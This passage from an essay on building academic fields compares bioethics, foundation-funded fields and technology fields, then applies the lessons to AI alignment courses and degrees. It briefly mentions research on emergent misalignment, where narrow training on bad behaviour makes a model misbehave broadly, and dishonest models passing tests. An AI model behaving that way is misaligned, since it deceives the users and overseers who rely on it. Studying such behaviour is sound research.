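| Survey | What it counted | American medical schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Required ethics course | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Any required exposure to ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1985 | Some teaching on human values in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | Separate required ethics course | 43 of 127 (34%) |
| 2000 | Separate required ethics course | 46 of 125 (37%) |
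| 2000 | Ethics within another required course | 104 of 125 (83%) |

Baker compares the first and third rows and says that 84% of schools required an ethics course by 1984. *Bioethics Education*, another encyclopedia article, describes what appears to be the same finding more loosely, as "some form of human values curricula". The later surveys make the looser description more plausible, because only about a third of schools had a separate required course in 1989. Ethics teaching did grow, but most schools added it to courses they already taught.

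This was also cheaper for the schools. Teaching ethics in small groups takes a lot of staff time. A requirement to teach a subject doesn't necessarily create a tenure line in it, and *Bioethics Education* describes the programmes' position in most medical schools as tenuous.

### The textbook that was ready

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who both worked at the Kennedy Institute, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Beauchamp was the Belmont Report's main author, and the book turned the report's three principles into four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice.

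Suppose an adult patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Beneficence favours giving it, and autonomy favours respecting her refusal. The principles help her doctors notice what is at stake. The book doesn't rank them, so the doctors have to decide how to weigh them in her case. They might ask whether she understands that she will die without the transfusion, whether anyone is pressuring her, and whether another treatment would work.

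The book's timing mattered as much as its content. Baker argues that doctors hadn't written an ethics textbook because nobody could sell one while medical schools didn't require the subject. When schools began to require it, Beauchamp and Childress's book was available. The first members of hospital committees and successive classes of medical students learned to discuss cases using the four principles instead of the AMA's code. In 1998 the Association of American Medical Colleges asked every accredited school to teach "the theories and principles that govern ethical decision-making", which is close to the book's language.

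This vocabulary was not inevitable. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018) reports that most prominent British bioethicists rejected the four principles, though they never agreed on an alternative. According to a course handbook at Manchester, bioethics could not give students answers to hard problems but could make them more aware of the issues and clearer in their thinking. An alignment textbook that appeared just as universities began to require the subject might become as influential as Beauchamp and Childress's, even if better accounts came later.

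### Why American doctors lost control

In *Before Bioethics* (2013), Baker argues that doctors lost authority over medical ethics because they had abandoned it. In 1903 the AMA revised its code and in effect left each doctor to judge his own conduct, a policy it kept into the 1970s. When dialysis and the research scandals forced the public to ask what doctors ought to do, the AMA had no authoritative answer, so officials, judges and foundations turned to philosophers, lawyers, theologians and sympathetic doctors.

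Europe provides a test because it had the same machines, but its medical societies kept control of ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service restricted dialysis to younger patients without a public debate.

Britain had a comparable scandal. In 1967 the doctor Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which described dangerous experiments on patients who didn't know they were taking part. He wanted a law requiring a committee with at least one outsider to review every research project. The press was sympathetic, but the government replied that ethics was a matter for the profession, and the *British Medical Journal* later called bioethics "an American trend". The British case supports Baker, because new technology and a scandal weren't enough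 to transfer authority while doctors still held it and politicians trusted them.

Later events fit his theory less well. In 1980 Ian Kennedy, an academic lawyer who had encountered bioethics while teaching in the United States, used a series of BBC lectures to demand that outsiders help set standards for doctors. His proposals resembled Pappworth's, but this time senior doctors took them seriously. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, distrusted professions that policed themselves. In 1982 it set up an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation and embryo research and chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead it.

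The government cut British universities' funding in 1981, and humanities departments needed to show that their work was useful, which gave the universities a reason of their own to take up bioethics. By the late 1990s, Britain had centres for bioethics and medical law in 13 places, from Edinburgh to Swansea.

Bioethics grew in Britain even though doctors there had not abandoned medical ethics, so the field can grow without a vacuum to fill. A government that wants outside scrutiny can also create demand for bioethics. In the 1990s, Singapore's government promoted it to reassure foreign companies that the country was a safe place to invest in biomedical research.

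Even in the United States, doctors also resisted outside involvement. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* draws on the historian David Rothman's account of the hearings in Congress, where medical witnesses told politicians that outsiders weren't competent to discuss such matters and implied that the hearings were wasting their time. The politicians' frustration contributed to their decision to create commissions on which doctors were a minority. This is compatible with the account in which doctors left a gap, since doctors who had no agreed position could still insist that nobody else should have one.

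Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, finds Baker's argument largely persuasive but has two objections. Baker never settles who belonged to the "medical profession" at different times, which makes it hard to say who failed. He also says a lot about formal codes but almost nothing about whether ordinary doctors followed them. Baker has since shifted his emphasis, and in *Making Modern Medical Ethics* (2024) he gives much of the credit to dissenters and whistleblowers, including an official who was demoted after she insisted on informed consent.

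I think the vacuum is a good explanation of why American outsiders gained so much authority so early, but it doesn't explain why bioethics spread. The field's academic growth also didn't always bring it authority. Until 2015, British courts mostly judged what a doctor should have told a patient by what other doctors would have done, even though universities had been teaching patient autonomy for decades.

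### What critics say

Researchers often complain about the burden of ethics review. In one well-known case, intensive care units in Michigan used a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infection rates fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal regulators decided that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and data collection stopped until they relented early the next year. Defenders of review can point to Beecher's 22 experiments and to Willowbrook, and can argue that delays are easy to see while nobody can count the abuses that a board prevented. These arguments support reviewing dangerous experiments much more strongly than they support reviewing a checklist.

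Money from industry is a more serious problem. Stevens reports the bioethicist Carl Elliott's complaint that drug and biotechnology companies pay bioethicists consulting fees and salaries, give money to their centres and put them on advisory boards. A bioethicist inside a company may be able to stop a bad trial before it starts, which a professor who reads about it afterwards can't do. But the company's bioethicist also has reason to avoid conclusions that would get her fired.

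Public money came with pressure too. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a Hastings Center grant for work on genetic technologies, partly because its reviewers thought the application was biased against technology. They also complained that the centre hadn't produced guidelines for genetic screening.

The Hastings Center began writing guidelines, usually for technologies it assumed would go ahead. It published advice on mass genetic screening but would not join a lawsuit by Black organisations against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. Stevens argues that in this way bioethics turned political challenges to science into manageable questions of procedure. The sociologist John Evans found something similar in the debate over human genetic engineering. He wrote that once the argument moved from the public to advisory commissions, rejecting the technology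 altogether was no longer an option.

Callahan came to share part of this criticism. He had wanted bioethics to ask what medicine was for, but he found it much easier to get money for practical work such as improving consent forms. He thought the four principles made this worse, because people who had applied them felt they had finished. The sociologist Charles Bosk added that the principles take American individualism for granted. The British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon replies that every culture accepts them in some form. Critics answer that people agree only because each interprets the principles differently.

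The principles are easier to defend as a practical aid than as something everyone agrees on. A hospital committee discussing a patient on a ventilator may have only an hour, and several of its members may have no training in philosophy. For such a committee, a list of four things to consider is much better than nothing. Callahan himself had written in 1973 that bioethics urgently needed shared principles to reach quick decisions. The shallowness comes mostly from people who treat the list as the whole analysis.

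It is still unclear whether bioethics is a discipline. The philosopher Onora O'Neill called it a meeting ground for several disciplines, and many of its contributors still describe themselves as philosophers, lawyers or sociologists. By Krishnan's criteria, it has an object of study and the institutions, but no agreed theory or method. It has grown anyway. Chadwick and Wilson even think the disagreement has helped, because it makes people think harder about the problems.

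### Bioethics by 2026

Bioethics now has a secure place in American medicine. For *Ethics Education in U.S. Allopathic Medical Schools*, Jarvis, Meltzer and colleagues (2023) sent a questionnaire to 157 medical schools. All 61 respondents said their schools gave first-year students some formal ethics teaching, and 89% reported a compulsory introductory course, according to *Ethics Education Is Inconsistent, But Students Are Interested*. Schools that care about ethics were probably more likely to reply, so these figures may overstate how common such teaching is. Since 2018, the field's American professional society has certified hospital ethics consultants.

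Bioethics has a weaker position in national politics. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells and chose Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, to chair his advisory council. The council recommended a four-year moratorium on federal funding for research cloning, and two members who dissented then lost their seats. Many bioethicists saw this as a political purge. President Obama's commission closed in January 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed another. Hospital committees and review boards continued because accreditation and research rules still required them.

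### What carries over to alignment

AI companies employ many alignment researchers and publish their own rules for how their models should behave. This makes them more like the British medical profession of the 1960s than like the AMA, which left a vacuum. If Baker is right, professors of alignment will have little authority over these companies until a government wants outside scrutiny. The British case suggests that this can change within a few years, for reasons that have little to do with the professors.

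Muehlhauser thinks American bioethicists shaped early laws and court decisions because they had already done enough work to count as the experts when commissions and judges needed some. A few centres and a few dozen scholars were enough to begin with. This is an argument for creating some university posts in alignment before there is much demand for them, and for giving their holders time to write about problems that companies don't yet have.

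Those scholars should also expect pressure to take for granted that the technology will be built. A company or agency that pays for advice will usually want to know how to release a model safely. It may be less willing to fund someone who asks whether anyone should build the next one. Tenure would protect a professor who asked that, but she would still need funding for her research.

Part of alignment is deciding on norms, such as whose instructions a system should follow when its developer and its user disagree, or how much evidence of safety a company needs before it releases a model. The history of bioethics is encouraging for this part. Philosophers and lawyers could work on these questions now, and a regulator or an accrediting body could make their answers compulsory, as happened with informed consent.

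But alignment is mostly a technical problem, and bioethics never had to solve one. When experts redefined death to include the permanent loss of all brain function, the new definition was most of what doctors needed to turn off ventilators and transplant organs that they had previously hesitated to take. No definition will make an AI system controllable. If a commission required every model to be honest with its users, developers would still need a training method that produced honesty and a test that a dishonest model couldn't pass.

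Making alignment compulsory too early could therefore do harm. Companies might set up review boards with no reliable test to apply, and a board's approval could make a dangerous model look safe. Alignment also needs computing power, access to the most capable models and people who can run experiments on them, so it will probably take at least as much money and time as bioethics did.

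## What happened when foundations set out to build academic fields?

Muehlhauser thinks the early funders of bioethics got lucky. Other American foundations have spent decades deliberately building a field, with very different results. The sums below are not adjusted for inflation, and the first covers only five years of a longer effort.

| Field | Main funder | Money | What it paid for | Result |
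|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | John M. Olin Foundation | At least $4.45 million from Olin and other foundations, 1985–1989 | Centres at leading law schools | A standard part of American legal scholarship |
| Geriatrics | John A. Hartford Foundation | $451 million, early 1980s to 2012 | Training, centres, research and curricula | Most training places for doctors go unfilled |
| Biomedical engineering | Whitaker Foundation | More than $700 million, 1976–2006 | Research grants, faculty posts, departments and buildings | About 80 departments |

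### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to explain and criticise legal rules. If factory smoke ruins a laundry's washing, a traditional lawyer asks whose rights the factory violated, while an economist asks which rule would prevent the damage most cheaply. The subject took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles.

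Early recruits found plenty of easy work. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he won tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He remembered articles going from idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. A young professor who can publish that quickly takes little risk by joining a new field.

Henry Manne, a law professor, did most of the organising in law and economics. He raised money for seminars, some lasting several weeks, that taught economics to law professors, and he ran others for federal judges. He founded the first law school centre in the subject, at Miami, and later moved it to Emory and then to George Mason. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his seminars, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. The seminars made economic arguments familiar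 in court, though attendance doesn't prove that the judges ruled differently afterwards.

The Olin Foundation funded Manne's fellowships, which paid for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is more than twice the one-in-five rate assumed earlier for doctoral students in alignment. The fellows had an advantage because law schools already had posts to fill, and an economist with a law degree could also teach contracts or bankruptcy.

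By the early 1980s law and economics was becoming respectable but was firmly established at only a few law schools. Olin, a conservative foundation that had learned about the field from Manne, began to pay for programmes at the most prestigious ones. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes followed at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto.

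Starting with elite law schools probably helped for several reasons. American law schools hire many of their professors from among the graduates of a few elite schools, so a course at Yale reaches people who will later teach elsewhere. A dean who can't judge a new subject can still see that Harvard has adopted it. Law schools also compete for the same students and professors, and don't want to look outdated. Less prestigious schools have little such influence on elite ones, so Manne's centre at Miami gave Yale little reason to open its own.

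The evidence for this explanation is confounded, though. The subject had already matured when Olin began funding it, and the later schools also received Olin's money, so the grants may have influenced them as much as Harvard's example did.

CHAI's opening at Berkeley led to far fewer than eight new alignment programmes in four years. One difference from law and economics may be that a law school could adopt that field by changing whom it hired for an existing post. A computer science department could also fill an existing post with an alignment researcher who can teach machine learning, but only if it preferred one to another specialist in, say, robotics.

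The Olin Foundation closed in 2005, as planned. By then law and economics no longer needed its funding, since law schools were paying the professors. Teles judged the field to be the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

### Geriatrics

Geriatrics, the medical care of older people, already had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, but it was still small for a country with a large generation approaching old age. The Hartford Foundation stopped funding most other areas to concentrate on it, and by 2012 had made 560 grants.

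Hartford paid to train doctors, nurses, social workers and their teachers in geriatrics. It also funded new centres, doctoral students, research and courses. With its grantees, it worked to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser thought the strategy basically worked, though some of the grants had disappointing results. He had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford.

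Recent recruitment figures suggest that verdict was too favourable. American doctors who want to specialise in geriatrics first train in internal or family medicine, then apply for a fellowship, usually through a national matching system. In the December 2025 match, according to NRMP's *Medicine and Pediatric Specialties* (2025), geriatrics filled 130 of its 318 places in internal medicine and 21 of its 70 in family medicine. Cardiology filled all 1,347 of its places. It was the preferred specialty of 2,118 applicants, while 138 preferred geriatrics through internal medicine.

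Programmes can fill some places after the match, so these numbers understate how many doctors train. But the number has also fallen. Programmes filled 52% of 400 places in 2021, or about 208, according to *Geriatric residency slots go unfilled, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The latest match filled 151, a drop of more than a quarter. Geriatrics was one of only eight subspecialties, out of 81, that filled less than half their places for 2026 (NRMP, 2026). Even the 169 doctors who matched a year earlier were far too few to replace those retiring, according to *Addressing the Gap* (2025) from UPMC, a large hospital system in Pittsburgh.

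Hartford could pay for training but had little influence over what happened to doctors afterwards. *Implications of Changes to the Federal Funding Landscape for Geriatrics Training Programs* (Rangan, 2025) summarises a 2008 Institute of Medicine report that attributed slow recruitment to a lack of mentors, stereotypes about old age, the complexity of the work and financial disincentives. A foundation can help with the lack of mentors, but it can't do much about pay when most of a geriatrician's patients have government insurance and the government sets the fees. Cardiology and gastroenterology, by contrast, are among the best-paid and most popular specialties.

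The record in geriatrics looks better when nurse practitioners are counted along with physicians. *Supply and Geographic Distribution of Geriatric Physicians and Geriatric Nurse Practitioners* (Xue, Poghosyan and Lin, 2024) counted 5,388 geriatric physicians in 2010 and 6,501 in 2020. The older population grew faster, so the number of geriatric physicians per older person fell by 12.7%. Over the same decade, the number of geriatric nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can treat patients themselves, tripled from 1,778 to 5,508. The combined supply per older person rose by 21.3%.

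Hartford had funded nursing as well as medicine, so it may deserve some of the credit. But nurse practitioners multiplied throughout American health care in those years, including in areas Hartford never funded. The combined supply was still small. The federal government had projected a shortage of 26,980 geriatricians by 2025, four times the number Xue and colleagues counted in 2020.

The match figures also don't count doctors in other specialties who learned some geriatrics because it was in their exams. For patients, this wider training may matter more than the number of specialists. An alignment funder could similarly try to get alignment into ordinary machine-learning degrees, whose graduates will build most AI systems.

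University teaching about old age has barely expanded either. Sugar (2024) found in *The Current Status of Academic Gerontology Programs in the US* that the number of associate, bachelor's and master's programmes in gerontology, the broader study of ageing, had stayed virtually the same for 20 years. Only the number of undergraduate minors had grown. Federal support has also been unreliable. Rangan reports that the government abolished its career awards for academic geriatricians in 2015 and brought them back in 2019. Funding for those awards and a related training programme then fell from $42 million in 2024 to $28 million in 2025.

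Geriatrics had journals, societies, a patient funder and an obvious social need, yet it still can't attract enough doctors. Alignment fellowships, for now, have far more applicants than places. That demand comes more from excitement about AI and the available jobs than from anything a foundation could sustain by itself.

### Biomedical engineering

Uncas Whitaker made his fortune in electrical connectors and believed that engineers could solve medical problems. When he died in 1975, researchers who combined engineering with medicine struggled to get funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) regarded engineering-heavy proposals as the responsibility of the National Science Foundation (NSF), and NSF sent medical proposals back to NIH. Most universities also resisted combining the two subjects, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*.

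The Whitaker Foundation started with research grants in 1976, many of them to young investigators. Its trustees decided to spend the whole fortune and close the foundation in 2006. This let them make grants large enough to change what a university did. They paid for new faculty, courses and laboratories, internships at 33 universities and 13 entire buildings.

From 1989 the foundation also gave a few universities larger development awards. The University of Michigan's *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center* describes an award that helped turn an existing programme into a department. The programme's director, Charles Cain, said a department would let its faculty concentrate on keeping the curriculum up to date.

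A later award helped create permanent posts. In 2001 the foundation gave Boston University $14 million, and the university added $18 million of its own. Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering* reports that the grant helped pay for a building and for 12 new faculty members, who also held secondary appointments in eight other departments, such as physics and pharmacology. Their main posts belonged to biomedical engineering, whereas the alignment centres described earlier mostly borrow professors whose posts belong to other departments.

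The number of biomedical engineering departments grew from 22 in the early 1990s to 80 by the time the Philanthropy Roundtable wrote its account. If the foundation deserved credit for all 58 additional departments, it spent about $12 million on each, ignoring the research it also funded. Most of the growth came at least 15 years after the first grants. Perhaps the development awards worked better than the early research grants, or perhaps universities couldn't open departments until the young investigators of the 1970s and 1980s were senior enough to run them. If the second explanation is right, alignment departments would probably be slow to build too.

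The Whitaker Foundation made its last 44 research awards after 27 years of funding young scientists, Anderson reported in *Whitaker F'dn awards to end*. The field did well without it. Conduct Science's *Biomedical Engineering* puts NIH funding for biomedical engineering departments at $483 million across 80 institutions in fiscal year 2026. The total is approximate because the company partly inferred which departments received awards made to hospitals. Even so, the NIH, which used to turn away biomedical engineering proposals, now gives the field more in two years than Whitaker gave it in thirty.

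Biomedical engineering departments would probably have appeared without the Whitaker Foundation, but later and in smaller numbers. Makers of scanners, implants and artificial joints wanted engineers who understood the body, and in 2000 Congress created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, goes too far in saying that the foundation "essentially invented" the discipline. Frank Blanchard, the foundation's spokesman, more modestly told JCI, a medical research journal, that it had been instrumental in doubling the number of departments.

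Support from industry and government explains much of the difference from geriatrics. Graduates of the programs Whitaker funded could find jobs in industry, and their professors could win federal grants after the foundation closed. The doctors Hartford helped train could also find jobs, but most of their classmates could earn more in other specialties. An alignment funder who planned to leave after twenty or thirty years would need to know who would pay for the research afterwards.

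### Two fields that scientists shut out

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that barely grew. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, but it has never attracted much money or scientific attention.

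Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They got a lot of publicity, which annoyed the scientists closest to them. For nanotechnology these were chemists, and for cryonics they were cryobiologists, who study what cold does to living tissue. Some of these scientists wrongly assumed that the publicity had brought in large sums. The advocates also wrote dismissively about the established fields, from which they might otherwise have recruited.

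The established scientists retaliated. According to a cryonicist's history of the dispute, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, and changed the bylaws of a professional society to keep them from joining. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser points out that the historian was not neutral.

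Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous but lost control of how it was used. In 2003, President George W. Bush signed a law to support nanotechnology research. The law's supporters largely excluded Drexler, and the money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Universities could likewise divert money for alignment to more feasible work.

Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the quarrels had made any difference. Reviving a frozen person and building a molecular assembler may be infeasible, which alone could explain the slow growth. The cause could also run the other way, since people with a weak technical case may turn to the public because scientists won't listen.

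Alignment began in a similar way, but unlike cryonics, it now has experiments that sceptics can repeat on existing systems. Good relations with computer scientists still matter a great deal, because they control most of the tenure lines that an alignment researcher could fill.

### How long technology fields take

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to be more systematic. They studied ten academic fields that each set out to develop a technology:

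- AI
- quantum computing
- fusion power
- solid-state batteries
- RNA vaccines
- lab-grown meat
- genetic circuits
- DNA nanotechnology
- atomically precise manufacturing, which is essentially Drexler's idea
- "engineered negligible senescence", a programme to repair the damage of ageing

They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract the money and expertise it needed without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. For every year of each field's history, they also recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as someone having built a prototype.

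Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years from the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme were still not self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, one after 31 years and the other after 40. The median understates how long fields take because it leaves out these two. Of all ten fields, five were self-sustaining within 19 years, and the sixth took 26.

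Funding alone was not enough for a field to succeed. All eight successful fields had received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a high risk of failure, and some then took more than a decade to become self-sustaining. The two unsuccessful fields also had such funding for a decade or more, but they lacked a working prototype of any kind and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. That opposition fits Muehlhauser's suspicion about hostile neighbouring fields, but it is hardly independent support, because he had looked at one of the same two fields.

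These ten fields did not need a prestigious advocate. That is some evidence against the weight Frickel and Gross put on high-status scholars, although a famous supporter may still speed up a field's growth. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* describes how Ned Seeman worked on DNA nanotechnology for about 20 years before the tools were good enough to attract many other groups. Research on RNA vaccines nearly stopped in the 1990s, when animals suffered deadly side effects and the field came to look like a dead end. Two scientists spent about a decade solving the problem.

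Tenure exists partly to protect people who persist like this, but universities don't always recognise them. Katalin Karikó, one of the two RNA scientists, never got tenure at the University of Pennsylvania and later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

Other fields grew rapidly because of a sudden event. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes, and the US government was funding the field within two years. Fusion research benefited from a false report in 1951 that someone had achieved controlled fusion, which convinced several governments that they were already in a race. No foundation could have planned either event, though researchers could respond quickly to Shor's discovery because some theorists were already working on quantum computing.

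Snodin acknowledged that he and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, working largely from Wikipedia and web searches. He also noted that the same person decided when the conditions held and when the field became self-sustaining, which made it easy to pick a year in which several conditions changed at once. He advised readers to treat the results as facts about these ten fields before applying them to any others.

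If alignment began when Yudkowsky founded his institute around 2000, it is now about 26 years old. Seven of the eight successful fields had become self-sustaining by that age. Alignment would probably be a borderline case, since governments and companies now fund it but a few donors still matter a great deal. Becoming self-sustaining wouldn't make it a discipline. Quantum computing became self-sustaining in 1996, when hardly any university had a department or degree in it.

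### Which histories get written

Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that funders across many fields have tried most of the obvious ways to build an academic subject, and that these often work. But he found his cases partly in collections of philanthropic success stories, then favoured fields that resembled research on AI risk and had good published histories. Fields that fade after one five-year grant rarely have such histories, so his sample probably overrepresents successes.

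Studying only the fields that succeeded can't show whether funding a centre helps to build a field. Suppose 100 foundations each pay for a centre in a new subject, and ten of the subjects thrive. Someone who later studies only those ten will find a centre in every one and may conclude that centres build fields, even though the other 90 centres achieved nothing lasting. To learn whether centres help, they would also need to know how often subjects thrive without one.

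Collections for donors are especially prone to this. *Science Philanthropy Stories* (Conn and Laney, 2025) describes the background, strategy and outcomes of each example, and nearly all the outcomes are good. One entry covers a new type of research organisation. No organisation of this type had yet completed its planned work, but the entry still reports positive signs, including that the organisations had secured their funding.

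Rich people's interests also affect which fields grow. Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government, is often cited as an example of patient field-building. Twenty-six scholars and thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. Friedrich Hayek later persuaded donors to support academics and writers for decades instead of seeking quick political victories. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the dominant economic ideas, the movement had an alternative ready.

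Muehlhauser thought this story broadly accurate but suspected that it left out the biggest reason for the movement's success, which was that its policies were likely to benefit large companies and their owners, who had the money to promote them. Law and economics had some of the same advantage, although many of its scholars leaned left. A funder who copied Hayek's plan for a cause without rich beneficiaries might achieve much less, even after waiting just as long.

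Environmentalism is the best counterexample among Muehlhauser's cases, because it grew enormously in the 1960s and 1970s even though it often obstructed business. Foundations gave new organisations essential early money, but the largest groups came to rely mainly on individual members and small donors. The movement was also lucky. The 1969 law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects owed almost nothing to the big environmental groups, which only later realised they could sue under it. But environmentalism was a popular movement, and an academic field is less able to rely on small donors, who seldom endow professorships.

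Alignment is in between. AI companies profit from systems that do what customers ask, so they have good reason to fund research that makes models more obedient. As in bioethics, foundation money may be most needed for the questions that companies would rather not pay for.

### What is worth copying

Teles warned people who admire what American conservatives achieved in the law against copying their organisations, which he thought would be the worst mistake. The Federalist Society, for example, began in the early 1980s among conservative students who felt out of place at mostly liberal law schools, and it gave them debates, contacts and confidence. A movement whose students already have plenty of company would gain little from a copy.

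He was more impressed by the conservatives' willingness to admit failure. Their first public-interest law firms each covered a region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever regulation favoured their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost the whole effort. He urged donors to organise around issues, compete over ideas in universities and stop funding work that was easy to measure but ineffective. Many of them moved their money. Two firms from the next generation, founded in 1989 and 1991, brought important cases to the Supreme Court on a scale that none of the first firms had come close to.

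Teles also noticed that some of the most valuable results were by-products. Manne's seminars created a network of sympathetic judges and professors, but people went because the classes were interesting. A seminar designed mainly to recruit them would probably have drawn fewer people. Alignment's organisers could learn from this, because some academics have felt that the field was trying to convert them.

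His advice to donors fits alignment less well. Successful patrons, he wrote, spread their grants widely and accepted vague goals that might take decades to reach. They knew the people they funded well and trusted their own judgement of them over numerical measures. This is a sensible way to fund a professorship, because nobody can measure its results after three years. But alignment's funders are already a close-knit group, and donors who rely on friends' opinions may not hear that a whole strategy is failing.

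Horowitz's report is therefore a better model for alignment than any of the organisations that followed it. A major funder could commission an outside critic to review the field's university grants and publish the result. The critic might start by asking why the centres still have no tenure lines of their own.

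## What would alignment students be taught when the subject changes every year?

Tenure lines usually come with teaching duties, so a university that created one in alignment would need courses for its holder to teach. Those courses could be out of date before they began. According to *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), a new AI degree can take one to two years to get through a university's approval process. Students can move much faster. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, posted one curriculum for its introductory reading group in spring 2026 and another that summer (MAIA, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026).

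### What students can use now

The two existing general textbooks both cover AI safety as a whole. One is the free *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hendrycks, 2025). Only one of its eight chapters is mainly about making a single AI system safe, and alignment gets one section of that chapter. Much of the rest covers older subjects such as game theory, complex systems and ethics. The Center's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* explains that these general tools should help readers adapt as the risks change.

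The other textbook is the AI Safety Atlas, from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. It is a literature review of more than 600 pages, according to *AI Safety Atlas*, a fundraising page on Manifund. It starts with what AI systems can do and the risks they pose, then covers strategies, governance, evaluations and technical problems. CeSIA says the Atlas is used in a master's course at two French universities, a course at the University of British Columbia and several bootcamps.

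Most people still first encounter the subject through shorter programs. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a free online course that takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. BlueDot calls it part of a talent pipeline, and its staff introduce promising participants to hiring managers. MAIA's reading group lasts eight weeks and has no work outside its weekly meetings.

Harvard's first AI safety course, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, was much more demanding. The head teaching assistant described it in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. To get in, students had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. For the midterm, they recreated one of five papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. For the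 final project, they produced a research paper and a poster.

The course had far more applicants than places, with 274 people filling in the interest form and about 69 taking part. It was cheap to run. Barak reimbursed roughly $50 per group for the midterm and $500 for the final project, so if everyone worked in groups of two to four, he paid at most about $10,000 to $19,000. Most groups spent much less. Staff time was harder to find. Barak had four teaching assistants, and the head assistant thought the course depended on people willing to put in a lot of time. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied to the post, offering possible help with administrative costs for universities that want to copy the course.

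Full degrees are further behind. The University of Florida is developing what it calls the first interdisciplinary master's in AI safety. The two-year degree would consist of three certificates of three courses each and a final project with an industry partner. Only one certificate covers technical safety, while the others cover the ethics of technology and AI governance. Higher Ed Dive reports that Sonja Schmer-Galunder, a Florida professor, is developing a master's focused exclusively on AI ethics. This is probably the same degree, and if so, its graduates may learn little about alignment.

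There are also programmes outside Florida. The organisers of the *AI Evaluation Programme*, which held its final week in Valencia, want to turn it into the first master's in AI evaluation and safety, and describe it as a first step towards a formal academic discipline. In Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, a participant praises the programme's mix of statistics, AI, human-computer interaction and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. *AI Safety Training Programs*, an online guide, lists a doctoral training centre in AI safety at the University of York that focuses on safe autonomous systems.

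Other universities are opening degrees in related subjects. The University of Leeds said it planned to launch a master's in AI ethics and society in September 2026. Imperial College London's master's will combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance, as Lee and Singleton report in *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree*. Oxford's one-year master's in law, governance and AI should admit its first students in 2027–28, according to the University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders*. The University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a nine-month degree with four core courses, including one on AI security, safety and governance. By December 2026, no university appears to have opened a full master's in alignment itself.

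### How quickly universities create AI degrees

Universities can act fast when students and employers want a subject. A Stanford report counted 19 American universities with a bachelor's degree in AI in 2023. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and found 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. A few of the extra 11 may be older degrees that the first search missed.

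Universities haven't agreed on what an AI degree is, either. The 66 majors with complete requirements online required between 3 and 42 AI credits, out of about 120 for the whole degree. About 70% required both a general AI course and a machine learning course, but no other course was compulsory in much more than a third of the majors.

Of the majors, 37.9% required an ethics course, as did 24.1% of the 87 minors. Muzny and colleagues had no separate category for safety or alignment, so these figures are only a loose guide to how much of either subject students must take. An ethics course might cover only bias and privacy, and a machine learning course might include a week on robustness. Probably very few of the majors require a course mainly about alignment.

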